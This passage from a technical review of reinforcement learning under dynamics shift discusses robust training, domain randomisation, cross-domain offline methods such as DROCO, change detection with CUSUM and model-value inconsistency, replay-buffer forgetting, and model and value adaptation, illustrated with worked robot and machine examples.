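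He, Liu and colleagues proved that an agent needs more experience as this ratio grows, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no limit. Their algorithm learns efficiently when the ratio is moderate, without any special assumption about the worst state. In a simulated test, its policies got worse as the ratio rose. These results concern agents that keep a table of states and estimate next-state probabilities, not value-aware models. But every algorithm, including value-aware ones, fails on the two-state example because the training environment lacks the necessary information.

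### When the worst state is worth nothing

Lu and colleagues also found a condition that makes it possible to learn from the training environment alone. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and in at least one state even the best robust policy must have a worst-case return of zero. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. Since rewards cannot be negative, every policy then has a worst-case return of zero from that state, so the agent does not need to have visited it.

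Their formula for the worst-case average shows what the assumption buys. With $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, it is

$$\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U_\rho(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\big(\eta-V(s')\big)_+-\rho\,(\eta-m)_+\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side contains the training probabilities, which the agent can estimate from experience, and $m$, the lowest value of any state. For the bridge, the maximum is at $\eta=10$, which gives $10-1-0.2\,(10-m)$, as before. An agent that has never seen the worst state does not know $m$, but the assumption sets it to zero.

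Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the next-state probabilities by counting, adds a bonus to the values of actions that it has rarely tried, applies the worst-case update with $m=0$, and acts on the result. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes of the order of

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A larger uncertainty set makes learning faster. With $H=100$, the bound is 20 times smaller at $\rho=0.2$ than at $\rho=0$. At every step the worst dynamics move a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state, wherever the agent is. A good position is therefore an advantage for only about $1/\rho$ steps, and the agent has smaller differences in value to estimate.

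The assumption is realistic when the worst outcome ends the task and the agent can do nothing about it, as when a drone crashes. Lu and colleagues apply it to a warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. If unfilled orders exceed a set limit, their model enters a failure state with zero reward until the episode ends. This is a deliberate simplification, since a real company would keep trading and try to clear the backlog.

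In the bridge example, the engineer could add 20 to the final reward of every trip. The flooded area would then be worth 0, the road 26 and the bridge 23 in the worst case, so the robot would still choose the road. This works only if the engineer knows that $-20$ is the worst possible result and that it ends the trip. If the robot could reverse out of the water, it would need to learn how, and the two-state example would apply again.

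Adding an artificial failure state to a task that has none satisfies the assumption but changes the problem. The agent now prepares for a chance $\rho$ of losing all later reward at each step. At $\rho=0.2$, it plans as if its chance of getting through ten steps were $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so it will favour quick rewards over larger ones that take longer. The right radius per step therefore depends on the length of the task.

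### Training on many simulated dynamics

An engineer who can alter the training environment can widen the support directly. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new settings for each episode, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and the agent learns the policy with the best average return:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim p}\big[J_m(\pi)\big]$$

NEUBAY's objective has the same form, but its probabilities come from the data, whereas here the engineer chooses $p$. Suppose the simulated probability of a slip is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5, and the robot cannot see the condition of the planks. The bridge is worth 7 on average, so the robot crosses. If the robot were trained for the worst setting instead, the bridge would be worth 5 and the robot would take the road.

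If some simulated bridges have collapsed, the robot also visits the flooded area and learns what it is worth. This corrects both errors that made the original robot fail. The robot switches to the road if more than 1 in 27 simulated bridges have collapsed, because $7-27p$ is then below 6. The share of collapsed bridges in the simulator therefore acts as the engineer's estimate of the risk, even if the engineer chose it only for variety.

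In their PushT experiments, Pinon and colleagues showed that training on varied dynamics can make a model worse if it has no memory for telling them apart. A value function without information about the current dynamics has the same problem, because it learns an average over all of them.

Ayabe and colleagues combined offline data with simulated faults. They first trained a conservative policy for simulated legged robots on data without faults. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the joint-torque errors that most reduced the policy's performance, and continued training the policy in a simulator that applied such errors in some episodes. For this last stage, they removed the penalty for departing from recorded actions, because a good response to a fault may differ greatly from those actions.

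The resulting policies were consistently more robust to torque errors than policies trained only offline, and they learned faster than policies trained from scratch. They were most robust when the test faults matched the training faults. Steadily increasing the share of faulty episodes made the policy worse at walking without faults, but adjusting the share to the policy's current performance reduced this decline. The search had targeted the original policy, so the errors it found may no longer be the most harmful ones for the final policy. Because the method uses no learned model, the results do not show how robust training affects a value-aware model.

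### Combining data from different environments

An engineer without an adjustable simulator may still have data from several environments. Cross-domain offline learning combines a small dataset from the target environment, such as a real robot, with a large one from a source environment, such as an imperfect simulator. Most methods try to prevent the source data from misleading the agent about the target environment. They do not prepare the agent for later changes in the target environment.

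In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy trained for the target dynamics can be fragile when the dynamics change at deployment. They trained a policy for the Hopper robot with IGDF, a method that selects the source transitions most consistent with the target dynamics. When they then restricted the movement of the robot's joints, the policy's score fell by 40.9% at a medium level of restriction and by 72.4% at a severe one. The losses were larger at every level when they trained with only a tenth of the target data. After a slight change to the robot's body, the score fell by 21.8% with the full target dataset and by 66.9% with a tenth of it.

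Their own method, DROCO, trains seven next-state models on the target data. For target transitions, it uses the ordinary IQL update. For a source transition from $s$ to $s'$, each model $i$ predicts where the same action would have led in the target environment, $s'_i$. The target for the action's value is then

$$r+\gamma\big[V(s')-\beta u\big],\qquad u=V(s')-\min_i V(s'_i).$$

Suppose a recorded step in the simulator led to a state with value 10, and the lowest value among the next states the models predict is 6, so the penalty $u$ is 4. With $\beta=1$ the agent uses a next value of 6, and with $\beta=0.5$ it uses 8. DROCO also limits the influence of very large value errors on training. As with the energy models of Fang and colleagues, the penalty reflects only differences that affect value, so a value-aware agent could use it too. DROCO itself is not value-aware, because its models predict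 next states and its policy acts without them.

In the unchanged target environments, DROCO averaged 69.1 over 16 datasets whose source robots had restricted joints. The next best method, OTDF, averaged 60.6, and IQL trained on the combined data averaged 57.8. The table shows how much of its score each of three agents lost when the environment changed after training. All three had learned to control the HalfCheetah robot, using source data from a version with a restricted joint. In the last test, the dynamics moved the robot at each step to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value.

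| Change after training | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints slightly restricted | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Body shape slightly altered | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Lowest-valued state nearby, largest distance | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

OTDF scored higher than DROCO in the unchanged environment (79.6 against 67.4) but lower after the change in body shape (about 30 against about 39).

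DROCO lost more than twice as much of its score when the body shape changed slightly as when the joints were slightly restricted. Qiao, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the source data, which included a restricted joint but no altered bodies. That is plausible, but the change in body shape may also be harder to handle, even though both changes are labeled "slight". A fairer comparison would train one agent on source data with a restricted joint and another on source data with an altered body, then give both the same test.

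The method's theoretical guarantee is also narrower than it seems. In its idealised form, DROCO uses the worst state within a distance $\epsilon$ of each recorded next state, much as ROMI does. Qiao, Yang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to limiting the Wasserstein distance between the old and new dynamics to $\epsilon$, but that limit restricts only the average displacement. If one crossing in ten ended in a flooded area 10 metres from the far side, the average displacement would be 1 metre, but a search within 1 metre of the far side would miss the flooded area. The guarantee therefore suits changes that move every outcome a little, such as a slightly weaker motor, but not rare jumps to distant states.

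The practical version replaces this neighbourhood with the predictions of the seven models, which were trained only on the small target dataset and may share the same errors. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 for all tasks gave slightly more robust policies that did slightly worse in the unchanged environment. Most tasks needed a $\beta$ of 1 or less.

Qiao, Yang and colleagues also replaced the rewards in 30% of the source transitions with random numbers, which had little effect on any of the methods. The real reward stayed the same, so the agents did well by ignoring the false ones. An agent facing a reward shift has to follow the new reward, so this test does not show that offline agents handle reward shifts easily.

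None of the cross-domain methods tested, including DROCO, performed meaningfully when the source and target were ant mazes with different layouts, or robot hands with different joints or shapes. A new wall changes where a familiar movement leads and may require a completely different route, which caution about nearby states does not help the agent find.

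## Detecting a change and adapting to it

Robust training prepares an agent for changes that the engineer can describe in advance. For any other change, the agent has to adapt after deployment. It must notice the change, decide which old data to keep, update its model and then update its value estimates. Researchers have tested these steps mostly on models that predict observations or encodings, and occasionally on value-aware agents.

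### Adding up prediction errors

One large prediction error may be noise. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up errors over time, so that a lasting rise sets off an alarm even if no single error stands out. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applied this test to DreamerV3. Let $z_t$ be the model's current loss on its dynamics predictions, minus the recent average and divided by the recent standard deviation. The running total is

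$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-k),$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t>h$. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary fluctuations from piling up. Yang used $k=0.5$ and $h=8$, with one reading every 100 frames. If a change raises the loss by two standard deviations, the total grows by 1.5 per reading and passes 8 at the sixth reading. In three runs in which gravity doubled for a simulated walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, and there were no false alarms before it.

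The "recent" average covers the last 100 readings. This prevents false alarms while the agent is still learning, but it also hides slow changes. If a bearing wears out over months, the average rises along with the errors and the total stays near zero. An engineer who expects wear should also compare the errors with a fixed baseline from when the machine was new.

Errors can also rise when the dynamics have not changed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learned model's errors typically grow towards the end of an episode, so a detector that compares late errors with early ones may detect only this trend. Comparing each error with errors from the same stage of earlier episodes avoids the problem.

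Averaging prediction error over many variables can hide a change in the dynamics. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) compared DreamerV3's predictions for the next 15 steps with what happened. They flagged a change when the error in either observations or rewards was more than three standard deviations from its rolling average. When they put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, it sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The average observation error barely changed, although the error in the car's angular velocity peaked clearly. Monitoring each variable separately would have caught the change, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

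A change may also affect only one action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes such changes and points out that a detector that looks only at states gets an intermittent signal, while one that also considers actions gets a clear signal whenever the agent takes the affected action. If the agent never takes that action, neither detector can detect the change.

For a value-aware agent, the engineer also has to choose which error to monitor. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) observes that a system with a learned encoding measures both its error and its confidence within that encoding, not against the world. If the encoding leaves out the thing that changed, the error may stay low. A natural alternative is the gap between the model's prediction and the observed reward plus the value of the observed next state. Harmless changes don't affect this gap, but it depends on the value function. When the delivery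 robot first reaches the flooded area, its value network outputs $+12$ where the model predicted 9, so the change looks like an improvement until the reward of $-20$ arrives. The test should therefore use the absolute size of the gap.

### Disagreement between the model and the value function

An agent with a model and a value function can estimate the same value in several ways. It can read the value of the current state directly, or imagine $k$ steps and read the value of the state it reaches:

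$$\hat v^{k}(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\,\hat r_i+\gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k)\Big]$$

If the model and the value function are both correct, the estimates are the same for every $k$. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) proposed the standard deviation of these estimates as a measure of what the agent does not know. The agent can calculate it before acting, without additional networks.

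They tested it on Muesli, a relative of MuZero whose model predicts rewards and values, in five games with computer-generated levels. The inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the inconsistency on new levels and improved the agent's scores there.

These tests involved unfamiliar situations. The packing machine illustrates a different kind of change, in the probabilities of familiar outcomes. Wear raises the chance of a jam from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the true value of the running state from 16 to 14.3. The table gives the estimates for that state before and after the change.

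| Situation | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wear | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| After the wear, nothing updated | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| After the wear, model updated | 16 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The inconsistency stays at zero after the wear because it is calculated from the old model and the old values, which still agree with each other, and uses no new observations. A CUSUM test on prediction errors would detect the extra jams. Inconsistency is more useful for the overheated motor, where the model and the value network have no data and may extrapolate differently. After the model update, it also measures how far the values lag behind the model.

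Filos and colleagues came closest to testing a dynamics shift when they raised the randomness of a small grid world from 0.1 to 0.5. A policy that avoided inconsistency still kept away from the one square missing from its data. The inconsistency signal made the agent more cautious after the change, but they did not test whether the signal could be used to detect the change.

Agreement between the values and the model is weaker evidence that the model is right in agents like Dreamer, which learn their values entirely from the model's rollouts. Training pushes these values to agree with the model even when the model is wrong.

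Two later methods use related signals, but neither uses them to detect a change after deployment. VIPO, the offline method from Chen and colleagues, uses the disagreement between two value estimates as a training loss for the model. EfficientTDMPC, from Evers and colleagues, calculates the mean and variance of the value estimates obtained with several value-equivalent dynamics networks. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that their formula underestimates the variance because it treats estimates that share a network as independent.

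### Which old data to keep

Most agents train on random samples from a replay buffer, so after a change they learn a mixture of the old and new dynamics. Suppose the packing machine's buffer holds 150,000 periods from before the wear. After 10,000 new periods, 52% of the recorded periods at normal speed end in a jam, and after 30,000, 55% do. The model's estimate approaches the true rate of 80% very slowly, even though the agent collected enough new data to estimate it accurately long before.

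The LoCA tests showed that deleting all the old data also removes data that is still accurate. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) therefore deleted only old data close to new data. They measured closeness with a network trained to place states near each other if a single action leads from one to the other. When a new transition arrives in a neighbourhood that is already full, it replaces the oldest transition there.

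On LoCA, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer estimated the reduced reward at about 2.5 instead of 1. With local forgetting, it learned the new reward and still remembered the reward at the other target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only the reward in their tests. They note that changed dynamics would also change which states are close together, so the agent would have to keep updating the network that judges closeness. For example, after a bridge collapses, the two banks are no longer neighbours, but data from the far bank may still be correct.

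After an alarm, Yang's agent, CAWM, keeps only the newest 10,000 transitions and continues training its existing networks. Yang compared it with an agent that kept all its data and another that replaced its dynamics model with an untrained one. The table shows average returns over three runs on the walking task.

| Change | Frames after the change | All data kept | Fresh model | CAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
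| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

CAWM's advantage over the fresh model was large at first and then almost disappeared. The agent that kept all its data did not recover in this time. In this comparison, Yang triggered the responses at the known moment of the change. When the CUSUM alarm triggered them instead, CAWM did just as well under doubled gravity, but Yang does not report this test for the weaker motors. All the runs for a given change also started from the same trained agent, so they are weak evidence of how results vary between agents.

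When gravity rose by only half, forgetting did harm. The agent with all its data returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that forgot levelled off at about 716. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a formula for estimating a single quantity. Suppose the quantity changes by $M$ and each observation has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The buffer holds $N$ observations, of which a share $\rho$ is outdated, and the newest $w$ contain an outdated share $\rho_w$. Using only the newest $w$ gives a better estimate if

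$$(\rho^2-\rho_w^2)\,M^2>\sigma^2\Big(\frac1w-\frac1N\Big).$$

The left side is the error that forgetting removes, and the right side is the extra noise from having less data.

For the jam probability, with 90,000 old and 10,000 new observations, forgetting would help after a change of only about half a percentage point. The threshold for the walking robot was far higher. Forgetting still lowered the return when the motors lost 40% of their strength, and raised it only when they lost 50%. A neural network has to learn much more than one number, and the formula leaves out the policy's dependence on the data.

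The next table shows DreamerV3's average returns on the same task over five runs. In the second column of returns, the agent always trained on its newest 10,000 transitions. In the last column, it used WMAR, a method that keeps a varied selection of past experience.

| Change | All data | Newest data | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
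| Strength switches back and forth | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

The old data is worth keeping if the old dynamics may return, as when a robot picks up a load and later puts it down. For an engineer who can't tell whether a change is permanent, keeping a varied selection of it is the best choice here, although this lowers the score by 120 points when nothing changes.

Yang and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, which is value-aware. Forgetting lowered its score by 123 points when the dynamics switched back and forth, and raised it by only 8, with a standard error of 15, when one motor failed permanently. TD-MPC2 still scored about 800 after the failure when it kept all its data, so forgetting had little room to help. The case for forgetting is therefore much weaker for this agent than for DreamerV3.

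Detecting a change was also easier than choosing how to respond to it. A detector based on how strongly the robot's joints respond to commands found the permanent loss of strength one episode after it occurred in all five runs. But a rule that used the detector's estimates to choose between using all the data and using only the newest data chose correctly in only three of those runs.

### Updating the model

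*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent can repair its model without rewards after the change. The model has an image encoder, a predictor for the next encoding and a reward network. After deployment, the agent trains only the predictor, by comparing its output with the encoding of the observed next image. The planner adds up the predicted rewards over 25 steps and has no value function. The model is not value-aware, but its training loss has the same form as the auxiliary loss that many value-aware agents use.

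The researchers tested eight changes in four simulated tasks. One change rotated the agent's pushes by 90 degrees, and another delayed its commands and sent them to the wrong axes. Each agent adapted over 500 episodes, and the researchers periodically measured its score, between 0 and 1, on 100 separate episodes.

| Method | Best average score | Average score over the 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
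| Model left unchanged | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| AdaJEPA, which starts afresh in every episode | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| PPO, a method without a model that receives rewards | 0.307 | 0.279 |
| JEPA-TTT | 0.678 | 0.571 |

JEPA-TTT improved on the unchanged model in all eight cases, and its prediction error fell by 83% on average. Keeping the updates from one episode to the next was essential. In a controlled comparison with the same number of updates, the best score was 0.729 when they were kept and 0.289 when they were not. The largest remaining gap was on the two-joint arm, where JEPA-TTT scored 0.76 and 0.69 under the two changes, while a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes of the new dynamics scored above 0.99 on both.

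Running 500 episodes on a real robot is rarely practical. Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) used three episodes in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*. Their robot arm pushes a box towards a position shown in a goal image. They changed the dynamics by either hiding a weight in the box, which moved its centre of mass, or laying a cloth under half of the track. The large pretrained model stays fixed, and small networks learn corrections both inside the predictor and to its output. The table shows success rates on the real robot, each measured over 30 attempts.

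| Method | Centre of mass moved | Friction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model left unchanged | 0% | 3.3% |
| All predictor weights retrained | 20% | 100% |
| LoRA, a small trainable addition to the weights | 30% | 66.7% |
| Corrections in both places | 90% | 100% |

The unchanged model had succeeded in 86.7% of attempts with the original box and track. In simulation, where only the centre of mass changed, the success rate was 56.7% with the corrections and 32.7% with LoRA.

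One of their checks shows that prediction error can be a misleading measure of an adapted model. They also trained corrections on the original box. On held-out recordings, these achieved 95% of the proper corrections' error reduction for the side camera and 72% for the wrist camera. With the shifted weight, however, they gave a success rate of 6%, compared with 72% for the proper corrections. Most of the error reduction evidently had nothing to do with the changed dynamics, so an engineer has to test the adapted agent's behaviour as well as its predictions. In simulation with the original box, the proper corrections lowered the success rate from 85.3% to 54%.

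Adapting over three episodes is still too slow if a drone's engine fails in mid-flight. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that adapts within a few steps and, like LeMémoire, leaves its network weights unchanged. The model combines three fixed predictors and relies more on whichever suits the recent errors. Each predictor also has a fast and a slow correction that respond to its errors. The fast correction keeps 80% of its strength from one step to the next, so a brief bump has little effect after ten steps. The slow correction builds up when an error persists, such as when a robot arm picks up a heavy load. To make these corrections, the model must first train on sequences in which the dynamics change.

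On five simulated datasets, ε-WM's average error over the next 40 steps was 16% to 34% lower than the best of ten other models. On recordings of real drone flights with faults, it was at least 13% lower. The ten included TD-MPC2, but the comparison measured errors in predicted states, and a value-aware model doesn't have to predict states accurately. The only control test used a simulated running robot with failing joints. Every model used the same planner, and ε-WM had an average return of 93.1, which was 13.8 more than the next best.

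### Updating the values

A dynamics shift can make a value network wrong even in familiar states if the network isn't updated, while a reward network remains correct there. The packing machine still earns 10 per period while it runs, no matter how worn it is, but its value falls after the shift.

| Method | What scores the imagined outcomes | Information needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| CAWM | Reward and value networks that keep learning | Rewards |
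| JEPA-TTT | A fixed reward network | None, if the network is still right in the new states |
| Corrections to a fixed model | Distance to the goal image | A goal image that still fits the task |
| ε-WM | The planner's own reward function | Whatever that function requires |

JEPA-TTT's fixed reward network predicted high scores poorly in the block-pushing task even before the dynamics changed. Only 114 of 90,300 validation images scored at least 0.5. The network's squared error was 0.00025 on average but 0.068 for scores above 0.7, which it consistently underestimated. Changed dynamics could make these rare states common, and the agent would have no rewards from which to correct the error.

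If the rewards are known and the states are familiar, the agent can correct its values without new rewards by running Bellman updates in the corrected model. The estimates for the worn packing machine moved from 16 towards 14.3 this way. If the change leads to new states, the agent needs rewards from those states. Without those rewards, the delivery robot at the collapsed bridge could correct its model and still keep crossing.

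Value-aware agents have a further difficulty because they also use values as targets for training their models. After the wear, IterVAML would at first fit the model to the outdated values of 16 and 8. MuZero's loss also requires observed rewards. An agent that receives no rewards after deployment could still train its model with an auxiliary loss on encodings, but it would need a separate reward network to correct its values.

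Domberg and Schildbach avoid these gaps by restarting all of DreamerV3's training after an alarm, using real rewards and only new data. When they weakened one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot, it walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. The error in its value estimates stayed high throughout the adaptation and began to fall only after the model and the policy had settled. Stopping training as soon as the model's error is low may therefore be too early.

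### When the first mistakes are expensive

Domberg and Schildbach point out that an agent of this kind has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. When they moved their model car from the simulator to a real track, it drove jerkily and crashed into the walls. It needed about 8 minutes to stabilise and about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, to earn as much reward as in the simulator. In one run with the four-legged robot, the adaptation never succeeded.

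How much an agent should adapt depends on whether it has a safe alternative. Domberg and Schildbach compare a factory inspection robot, which only has to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, with a rover on another planet, which has to keep trying even at the risk of further damage. An agent with a safe alternative can switch to it as soon as the change detector raises an alarm, and the engineer can then decide whether collecting new data is worth the risk.

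Suppose an alarm has sent the delivery robot back to the safe road, worth 6, and there is an even chance that workers have since repaired the collapsed bridge. If they have, the test crossing and every later trip each gain 3. If they haven't, the robot loses 26 once. On average, the test is worthwhile if at least nine trips remain, counting the test. But if the water would also destroy the robot, a failed test would lose the 6 from every later trip as well, and the test would not be worthwhile however many trips remained.
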